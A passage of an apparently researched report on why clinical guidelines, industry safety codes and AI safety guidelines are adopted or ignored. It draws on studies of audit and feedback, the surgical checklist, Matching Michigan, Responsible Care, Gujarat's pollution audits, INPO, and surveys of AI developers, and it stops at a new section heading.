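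Guideline organisations can also keep people with conflicts off their panels, or at least in the minority. This should reduce the influence of money more than disclosure does, though it may exclude some of the most knowledgeable specialists. It also works only if organisations follow the rule. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 41 organisations that claimed to require most panel members to be free of conflicts, and 25 of them had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. Some of those ties may have fallen outside an organisation's definition of a conflict, but a doctor who compares the policy with the disclosures has good reason to doubt both of them.

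## What has got guidelines into use when it was tested?

When researchers test ways of getting doctors to follow guidelines, adherence usually rises by a few percentage points and occasionally by much more. These studies measured what doctors did, so they are a better guide to changing practice than surveys of whom doctors trust, but they rarely measured buy-in. Early reports described very large improvements from two safety programmes, a checklist for surgical teams and a campaign against infections in intensive care. When governments extended these programmes to whole health systems, researchers could not show that either worked as well as it had at first.

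### How much reminders and other strategies add

An implementation strategy is a method of increasing adherence to a guideline, such as reminding doctors of a recommendation or showing them how often they follow it. Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies*, reviewed 235 studies of these strategies. They included only studies that objectively measured doctors' behaviour or patients' health, not those that relied on doctors' general accounts of their own practice. The table shows the results of trials that randomly assigned whole groups, such as practices or hospitals.

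| Strategy | Number of comparisons | Median gain in adherence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 14 | 14.1 |
| Educational materials | 4 | 8.1 |
| Audit and feedback | 5 | 7.0 |
| Several strategies together, including visits to doctors by a trained educator | 13 | 6.0 |

A gain of 14.1 points means that about 14 more of every 100 patients who should receive a piece of care do receive it. A clinic that had been giving the care to 57 of every 100, the average rate in the Australian record study, would now give it to 71, and 29 would still go without.

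The table can't reliably rank the strategies, because each median comes from different trials of different guidelines. Educational materials did better than audit and feedback, but that rests on only four comparisons for materials and five for audit and feedback. The result for materials also fits poorly with the Institute of Medicine's conclusion that distributing guidelines has little effect. The result for reminders is more reliable, and it makes sense if doctors often fail to follow guidelines because they forget, a cause that their own explanations tend to understate.

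Combining strategies seemed no more effective than using a single one, according to *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?* (Grimshaw and Eccles, 2004), which drew on the same review and reported a median gain of about 10% across all studies. Organisers may have saved combinations for the hardest problems, which would make them look less effective than they are. Combinations also cost more, and British health service staff told Grimshaw's team that they could generally afford only to send out materials and hold short lunchtime meetings.

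Nor did higher adherence necessarily improve care, since only three of the guidelines in the review were explicitly based on evidence.

### How audit and feedback works

Audit and feedback means measuring professionals' work against a standard and showing them the results. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, describe it as a cycle of five steps. Suppose a health authority wants doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics for children's colds:

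1. It discusses the topic with the doctors and others whose help it needs.
2. It chooses a measure, such as the share of children with colds who receive an antibiotic.
3. It uses records to compare each doctor's prescribing with a target.
4. It gives the doctors their results and helps them to improve, for example by suggesting what to tell worried parents.
5. It measures again to check that any improvement lasts.

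The method relies on doctors wanting to close any gap they see between their performance and the target. Ivers and Foy list three common reactions that get in the way. Doctors say that their patients are unusual, that the figures are unreliable, or that they cannot see how to improve. The first two objections are sometimes correct, since routine records may leave out facts that justified a doctor's decision. Doctors who cannot see how to improve need practical advice rather than more data.

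Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 25 Chinese hospitals of a programme to reduce antibiotic prescribing. Doctors in the programme reviewed prescribing at monthly meetings, and those in the top 10% for antibiotic prescribing had to explain why they had not followed the guideline. Within six months, antibiotic prescribing for children with upper respiratory infections fell from 82% to 40%, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% in hospitals that carried on as usual. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the programme reduced prescribing by 29 percentage points. It also trained doctors and educated parents, so the reduction cannot be attributed to feedback alone.

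Most programmes achieve far less. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review from an international network that assesses medical research, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. In trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points, or about three more patients per hundred receiving the recommended care. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and another quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. The mean gain was higher than the median, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), partly because a minority of large gains raised it.

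Feedback tended to work better when doctors had more room to improve, received figures for their own work rather than their team's, and could compare themselves with top performers. It also worked better when a respected local colleague, often called an opinion leader or champion, took part and already knew the recipient. Having recipients help write the improvement plan made no significant difference, which fits the weak results from trials of local adaptation.

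Cochrane also found that repeated feedback had smaller effects than feedback given once. This is surprising, because a single report should be easier to ignore than a series. These findings come from comparing different trials. Organisers may have repeated feedback where the first round had failed, so the smaller effects do not show that repetition does harm.

Feedback works best on things that doctors control. Ivers and Foy describe a trial of 144 general practices in West Yorkshire in which a package of feedback, visits and computer tools reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. The package had no effect on diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do, so more enthusiasm from the doctors would probably not have been enough.

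Some trials have also found benefits for patients. In one that Ivers and Foy describe, researchers randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments either to carry on as usual or to join a programme that charted their results every quarter. Surgical team members in each participating department trained to lead meetings, kept a logbook, put up posters and drew up an improvement plan. The rate of major complications and other serious events fell by 0.9 percentage points more in these departments than in the others, or about one fewer for every 110 patients.

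### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team stops at set points to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given any antibiotics the patient needs. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced the checklist.

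The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes for the checklist when the study's results came out. Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklists. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* notes that hospitals in England and Wales had until February 2010 to start using the checklist.

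Ontario also told its hospitals to adopt the checklist, which allowed researchers to test it in ordinary use. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues asked every acute care hospital in the province when it had started using the checklist (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). They then used health service records to compare the three months before with the three months after.

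| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Design | Before and after, no comparison group | Before and after, no comparison group |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Deaths within 30 days | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Use of the checklist | Incomplete | Hospitals reported very high compliance |

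Neither of the small falls in Ontario was statistically significant. Hospital stays, readmissions and emergency visits did not improve either. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reported that deaths did not fall even among high-risk groups such as elderly patients.

### Why Ontario's results were different

Hospital staff may have filled in the form without using the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, questioned the reported compliance in an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes after an operation in which nobody stopped to talk. If that was common, Ontario's hospitals had adopted the checklist on paper without changing their daily work, a pattern known as decoupling. The study provides little evidence either way, because it relied on hospital records and nobody watched the operations.

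Form-filling could explain the whole difference between the two studies only if it was extremely common in Ontario. In the eight hospitals, complications fell by 36% even though staff did not complete every item. If using the checklist properly always has that effect, and the true fall in Ontario was 10%, about ten times the recorded fall, then staff there would have started using it properly in fewer than three operations out of ten. That is possible, but it would mean that they were much more careless about the checklist than staff in the eight hospitals.

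Another explanation is that the Ontario study was too small to detect a benefit, which is plausible for deaths if the benefit was modest. The death rate fell by 0.06 percentage points, or about 60 fewer deaths among the roughly 106,000 operations in the second period. That reduction would be important if real, but it could be due to chance. The study was easily large enough to detect an effect like the first study's, which would have meant about 350 fewer deaths. Sample size is an even less convincing explanation for the complications, which hardly changed.

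The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements during the same year could have contributed. Its hospitals had agreed to take part in research, and their staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were counting complications. Patient Safety Solutions describes a debate about whether patients were helped by the checklist itself or by the change in culture that came with it. If the change in culture was responsible, a government could not reproduce the result by requiring the checklist. Ontario's study had no comparison group either, but it covered nearly all of the province's hospitals rather than a small selection.

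Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, though the two studies covered different mixes of operations. Routine records may have missed some complications, and three months may have been too short for surgical teams to get used to a new way of working.

Other studies do not settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American one in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Infections after heart surgery in that study rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, possibly by chance, and deaths barely changed. When researchers examine many types of operation separately, they will often find a striking improvement in one by chance. A later review of 13 studies, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative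 Adverse Outcomes*, included no randomised trials.

The first study probably overstated the checklist's effect, and Ontario's hospitals probably made less real use of it under the mandate than they reported. To find out how much each explanation contributed, researchers would have needed to observe operations and compare hospitals that used the checklist well with hospitals that only filled it in.

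### Michigan's programme and England's copy

More than 100 intensive care units took part in Michigan's Keystone project, which aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that carry drugs into a large vein). Staff were to follow five practices: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, prefer a vein near the collarbone, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 for every 1,000 days that patients had a line in place.

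This study also lacked a comparison group, but a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than others. The evidence is therefore better for Keystone than for the surgical checklist.

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat the success with Matching Michigan, which ran from 2009 to 2011. Nearly all of the country's adult intensive care units joined, and their infection rate fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48. The fall alone doesn't show that the programme worked.

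But units joined in stages, and infections were falling just as fast in those still waiting to start. Each new group began at about the infection rate the previous group had already reached. Infections that patients caught before intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme did not target them. The improvement did not speed up after the infection-prevention training. Most of it therefore seems to have been part of a wider trend.

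The programme may still have contributed to that trend. Its materials were on a public website, so waiting units could use them early, and some may have tried harder because they knew their turn was coming. The rates also depend on how often staff tested for infections, since a unit that tests less will tend to find fewer. In a check of 17 units, some took about eight times as many blood samples per patient per day as others.

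### How English staff received it

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. In one programme unit, staff said the programme had transformed their care. In five, they said it had boosted improvements already under way. In the other 11 programme units, they gave it little credit for anything except a new system for collecting data.

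Many staff saw the programme as another order from the government. The health department had been promoting much the same procedures since 2007, and staff had found earlier infection campaigns harsh. One senior doctor said the programme was "dumped on top of us from above" and would have preferred the same content from a professional society. The agency had appointed a respected intensive care doctor and a senior nurse to lead it, but staff still distrusted a government body. In Michigan, a prestigious university and the state's hospital association had run the programme, and units met every six months. English units attended two training events and had little contact afterwards.

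Others objected that they had already solved the problem. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Staff wondered why the programme ignored pneumonia in patients on ventilators, a problem they considered more urgent. Some units were right that they had little left to gain, but others had not collected their data carefully enough to know. When the figures showed a high infection rate, some doctors dismissed them as inaccurate.

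The programme also told staff to wear hats and masks when inserting a line, a minor recommendation that some senior doctors refused to follow because they thought the evidence was poor. One said they would not ask junior colleagues to follow it either. A single item that looks unsupported can make a guideline less credible, even if the rest is sound.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues nonetheless saw consistently good handwashing and wide use of the recommended practices in all the units, including the two outside the programme. Staff could therefore dislike the programme and still believe in the practices. However, the researchers did not formally measure adherence, and people may wash their hands more carefully when someone is watching.

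However, only eight of the 17 participating units understood that staff should go through the checklist while inserting the line rather than complete it afterwards, and only two consistently used it that way. This shows how easily a checklist can turn into paperwork, though it does not prove that the same thing happened in Ontario's operating theatres.

Respected senior staff made the biggest difference. In the unit that changed most, a young consultant persuaded colleagues, followed the rules himself and had nurses watch him insert lines, so that junior doctors could see the rules applied to everyone. In another unit, the lead consultant's support allowed nurses to insist that junior doctors put on gowns and masks. But one junior doctor had inserted lines wearing only gloves because a consultant would not allow any other way.

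These interviews may not capture how each unit developed, since the researchers visited only once and relied on staff to say what had influenced them. Comparisons with Michigan are also uncertain, because nobody made similar observations there during the original programme and researchers only later worked out why it had succeeded. One of the study's authors had been Matching Michigan's clinical lead, which gave him a stake in the findings, though they were not favourable to the programme.

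### When buy-in is needed

Buy-in matters most when people can appear to comply without doing the real work. A hospital can check whether a surgical team completed a checklist much more easily than whether its members listened to each other. A mandate may therefore produce completed forms, but the useful part still depends on people thinking it is worth doing. When compliance is easier to see, as with wearing a gown, a nurse with a consultant's backing can enforce the rule whatever the junior doctor thinks of it.

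Not everyone has to be convinced at the start. In the English units that improved, a few committed leaders brought others along through persuasion, example and sometimes compulsion. The programme came from the national government, which alienated staff in some units, but some leaders in other units found this useful because they could tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory and ask managers for equipment.

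Buy-in can also come after people start using a guideline. Staff in the transformed unit had not realised how high their infection rate was until they collected data for the programme. The rate shocked them into changing, and they later saw infections fall to zero, which probably strengthened their support. But this was one unit where staff trusted the data, and similar figures changed nothing elsewhere.

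Sometimes more buy-in would achieve little because the obstacle is one of Cabana's external barriers, such as a lack of time or equipment. Many English units kept everything needed for inserting a line in one pack or on one trolley, which made the recommended method the default and saved staff from having to look for a sterile drape. Dixon-Woods and colleagues did not test how much the packs helped. The results for reminders give more reason to think that such small changes work.

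Before trying to persuade staff, an organisation that wants higher adherence should therefore find out whether they disagree with a guideline, forget it or cannot follow it. A survey about Matching Michigan would have found a lot of resentment in units where staff already washed their hands and used the right drapes. Another campaign to persuade them might only have annoyed them more.

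## Why do companies sign outside safety codes, and do they then keep them?

Companies may sign a safety code for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a damaged reputation or the threat of a new law. In the best-studied case, the American chemical industry, firms that signed a code did not cut their toxic emissions faster than firms that hadn't signed. Codes seem to work better when an outsider can check on companies and punish them, but adding an auditor alone has not reliably helped.

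### Reasons to sign

The chemical industry's code is called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched it in the late 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association is outside each member company, but it is less of an outsider than a government ministry because executives from chemical firms sit on its board.

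Reputation was an important motive. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful firm could therefore lose its good reputation because of a competitor's accident, and could do little about it alone. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government distrust.

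The industry also expected stricter laws after Bhopal, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Governments sometimes explicitly offer firms lighter enforcement in return for joining a programme. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which firms certified as "clean" can in effect delay inspections and possible fines.

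If a code heads off a new law, firms that never signed it benefit too, so a firm needs some reason not to leave the effort to others. Firms with more to lose from the industry's bad name have such a reason. Only 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. (They measured fame by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised.)

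Customers, investors and insurers can also make signing worthwhile. Some managers of socially responsible funds rewarded firms for adopting trade association codes, and nuclear power companies have had to satisfy their insurer. Other firms may copy their rivals. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field often become alike as each tries to cope with uncertainty. A firm that doesn't know what regulators will want may feel safer signing whatever its competitors have signed. Imitation is hard to prove, though, because the firms may each have signed in response to the same accident.

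Finally, some executives sign because they want fewer people to get hurt, but a signature doesn't distinguish them from executives who sign for other reasons. Better evidence would be money spent on precautions that nobody outside the company would notice.

### How a company can sign without changing

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of decoupling, in which organisations separate their formal rules from their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt many of these rules because the world around them expects it, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Organisations decouple to keep these benefits without disrupting their work. They also tend to rely on confidence and good faith rather than inspection, which would expose the gap.

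Responsible Care easily allowed this. It had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less office paper. A plant could appoint a pollution manager, write a waste plan, meet its target for office paper and release as much solvent as before, yet truthfully report progress to the association every year.

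Decoupling can result from naivety as well as deception. The chief executive in this example may sincerely believe that the plant is getting cleaner. Similarly, staff at some Ontario hospitals may have completed surgical checklists without realising how little had changed in the operating theatre.

The association also could not easily check whether members kept the code. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, limited the penalties the association could impose. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistently ignoring the code, but had never done so.

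### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using emissions reports that American law requires from plants handling large amounts of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996.

They weighted the pounds released of each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. The weights were based on the size of spill that triggers an official report, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants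 counting for more.

Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. A stricter analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between firms, found no significant difference between members and non-members. But that analysis relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study, when membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

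The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could have pointed to a large reduction since signing whether or not the code had helped. King and Lenox compared the years before and after 1990 and found that non-members had sped up their improvement but members had not. They suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards firms that hadn't signed.

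The emissions figures could make members look dirtier than they were if members reported their releases more carefully. King and Lenox also explained little of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions often fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay flat for years. But later work is consistent with their findings. Vidovic and colleagues cite an analysis of data up to 2001 that tried to correct for the kinds of firms that joined. It estimated that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants.

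Membership may still reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate holds only if pressure from pollution regulators made firms more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. The second condition is questionable, because a firm that repairs leaking valves to satisfy pollution inspectors may also prevent a fire.

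If the code did reduce accidents but not pollution, self-interest could explain the difference. An explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts press coverage, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

### Firms that want cover

When the programme began, members also emitted more than expected for their size and sector, and they tended to work in dirtier sectors than other firms. King and Lenox think some may have joined so that, after an accident, they could argue that they had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent.

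A code without checks is most attractive to careless firms because they get the benefits of signing without paying for the safety work. Suppose an industry has 50 careful firms and 50 careless ones. If 20 of the careful firms and 40 of the careless ones sign an unchecked code, two thirds of the members will be careless, compared with a quarter of the non-members. An insurer that gave members a discount would mostly be rewarding careless firms. Careful firms would then have less reason to join, since membership would no longer distinguish them.

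This process was limited in Responsible Care. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join after 1990, or that clean ones were leaving. Dirty firms may also have joined because they had the most to learn from other members, but then we would expect them to have improved faster after joining.

Signing a code gives a company cover only while outsiders cannot easily see how it behaves. King and Lenox could test the chemical firms' claims because plants had to publish their emissions, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

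### What changed when certification became compulsory

The association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, first tried a voluntary peer review in 1996. Reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but did not measure its emissions or look for legal violations. When the student newspaper Duke Chronicle covered King and Lenox's criticism in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited their research with directly helping to improve the programme.

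Compulsory certification began in 2005. Accredited auditing firms visited each member's headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

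Some benefit may have gone unmeasured. Members knew about the audits from 2002, so any that cleaned up early would have made the years before 2005 look better and the change look smaller. But there are also good reasons to think the audits achieved little. To be certified, a company needed a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but it did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Also, by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so auditors were often confirming that members did what the law already required of them and their competitors.

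### Codes with outside audits

The Council modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management from the International Organization for Standardization. To be certified under ISO 14001, a plant has to pass an outside audit. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues reviewed the research on the standard and judged two studies the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Both compared certified and uncertified facilities over time and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more. Potoski and Prakash concluded that outside audits might keep companies to their commitments even if the public never sees the results.

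A 2005 study found that certification was weakly associated with less improvement in emissions. Some of the earliest favourable studies relied on questionnaires in which the people rating the standard's effects had probably helped decide to adopt it.

ISO 14001 may look more effective than the Responsible Care certificate because plants choose whether to seek it. A manager who has already decided to cut pollution might apply for ISO 14001 in the same year, and the plant's emissions would then fall even if the audit had no effect. Researchers can try to correct for this but cannot easily rule it out. The Council required all its members to get certified, including reluctant ones, so the Responsible Care results are probably a better guide to what happens when an outside body requires audits.

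### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An audit is also worth little if the auditor has a reason to please the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. These audits are required by law, not by a voluntary code, but plants hire and pay their own auditors. Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. For example, auditors needed a licence and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

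Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost around 40,000. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system:

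1. The researchers chose the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit.

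| System | Auditors' readings just under the particulate limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In 29% of readings across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported that a plant complied. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one, which suggests that the reform made auditors more honest rather than simply attracting honest auditors.

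About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. They had good reason to, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders and had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten in the year before the study. Honest audits might have had much less effect if nobody had been likely to act on them.

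Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If only the fee rose, for instance, an auditor could still write a flattering report. The same conflict of interest can arise when AI companies pay the evaluators who test their models.

### The nuclear industry's institute

American nuclear power companies are the usual example of an industry that policed itself well. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

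INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect plants against standards that the companies helped to develop. Each plant gets a confidential rating, which the public does not see but which INPO shares with the heads of the other companies. A chief executive whose plant has done badly therefore has to face colleagues who know it, and who have reason to be annoyed. As the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains, the companies support INPO because they recognise that any one of them can affect all the rest. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's government regulator.)

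A poor rating can also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account. INPO can also turn to the regulator, the NRC. By 2000 it had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, according to King and Lenox, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90% in the three years before the article. This looks like an impressive gain in reliability, but it is only an indirect sign of safety. Counting serious accidents doesn't show much either, because they are so rare.

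It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear station took part, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The accident frightened the companies, and the NRC tightened its rules around the same time. Reactors might have become more reliable even without INPO, just as infections fell in English intensive care units that had not yet joined Matching Michigan.

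Even if INPO deserves most of the credit, nobody can say which of its features was responsible. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that the involvement of chief executives was the key. King and Lenox put more weight on the regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that government regulation reduced competition among nuclear companies, which presumably made it easier for them to share lessons. These features reinforce one another. A bad rating from colleagues is more worrying if the insurer and the regulator may hear about it, and a company may be more open with inspectors who won't publish what they find.

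After the 2010 oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling suggested that the oil industry create a body like INPO to supplement government regulation. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* discusses that suggestion. The commission's *Safety is not proprietary* called for both more effective government oversight and a change in the industry's safety culture. An industry that set up peer inspections without a strong regulator would be copying the part of INPO that companies accept most easily, and it might end up with something closer to Responsible Care.

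## How do AI engineers and product teams treat guidelines written outside their team?

AI engineers mostly say that safety and ethics matter, but many find outside guidelines too vague to apply, or lack the time and authority to apply them. Researchers have usually asked engineers about their work rather than watched them do it, so there is better evidence on buy-in than on whether engineers follow the guidelines.

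### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics for people who work in computing. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short ethical scenarios, after telling some of them to consider the code. The researchers' university, NC State (2018), reported no significant difference between participants who had reviewed the code and those who had not.

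Imaginary scenarios would normally make the code look more effective than it is, because participants who had just read it knew which answers it favoured. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that reading a general code once has little effect. A code might do more if a team discussed it regularly or an employer enforced it.

The researchers also asked whether participants had heard news stories about bad practices in the industry. Those who knew of a story were less likely to say they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. A real case may be easier to apply than a principle. But the sample was very small, and developers who follow such news may already have been more careful.

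### What developers worry about and what they do

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on AI models that someone else trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed another 86 practitioners, and classified 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. The table compares the survey respondents' worries with the problems described in the reports.

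| Concern | Respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Incidents that involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used to adapt a model | 97% | 7.6% |
| Unreliable model | 87% | 50.3% |
| Malicious use | 87% | 27.7% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 81% | 30.9% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 78% | 32.4% |

The problem developers seem to worry about most is rarely reported as a cause of harm, but the reports may miss cases because they come from members of the public, who can see a chatbot's insult but not the data that caused it. The incidents also involved other people's systems, so they cannot show whether these developers' own precautions worked.

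The interviews suggest that developers do more about safety late in a project than early. Of the 18 developers, 14 described testing their models for safety, but only five described looking into a model's risks when choosing it, and only three described examining the data behind it. Developers who did not mention a step may still have taken it. The tests ranged from asking a model a few random questions to combining automatic scores with human review. In the survey, 12.8% of respondents said they never collected users' feedback about safety, and the true figure may be higher, since people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow guidelines.

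The interviewees were probably more interested in safety than most developers. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and interviewed 13 of them, plus five people they already knew. Developers who adapt existing models may also work differently from the engineers who train the largest ones.

### Rules that need interpreting

Seventy-nine percent of survey respondents agreed that interpreting safety policies was a challenge. One interviewee's policy banned "untrusted" software libraries from outside the company without clearly defining "untrusted". The team sometimes had to decide for itself which libraries the ban covered, so even an engineer who supported the rule could break it by accident.

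Respondents also complained of too few staff (83%) and too little money or time (74%). Most respondents agreed with nearly every challenge the survey listed, so these figures can't show which obstacle matters most. The interviews show more clearly how much a workplace can affect what developers do. Company policy required one developer to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another developer, in a small team, relied on a verbal agreement that nobody would take devices with sensitive data out of the office.

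In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) describe a free online tool they built to make ethical guidance more practical. It arranges advice by stage of development, from design to monitoring, with a separate section for self-driving cars. In January 2024 they emailed a survey about the tool to 40 companies in the self-driving car industry and received nine responses. All nine found the tool relatable, but when asked about adopting it, three said yes and three said no.

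Nine people are too few to represent the industry, and the companies that didn't reply could have had any reason, from disapproval to too much email. The comments are more useful than the counts. Respondents wanted examples, step-by-step instructions and a clear distinction between critical and optional steps. Some still found the language too high-level, even though the researchers had tried to avoid this.

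Clearer instructions may not be enough either. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed an AI fairness checklist together with practitioners. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, cite that work as showing that such checklists depend on the organisation around them to work. For example, if a checklist asks whether a team has tested its model for bias against older users, the team still needs time to run the test and someone with the authority to delay the release if the model fails.

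### When the employer wants something else

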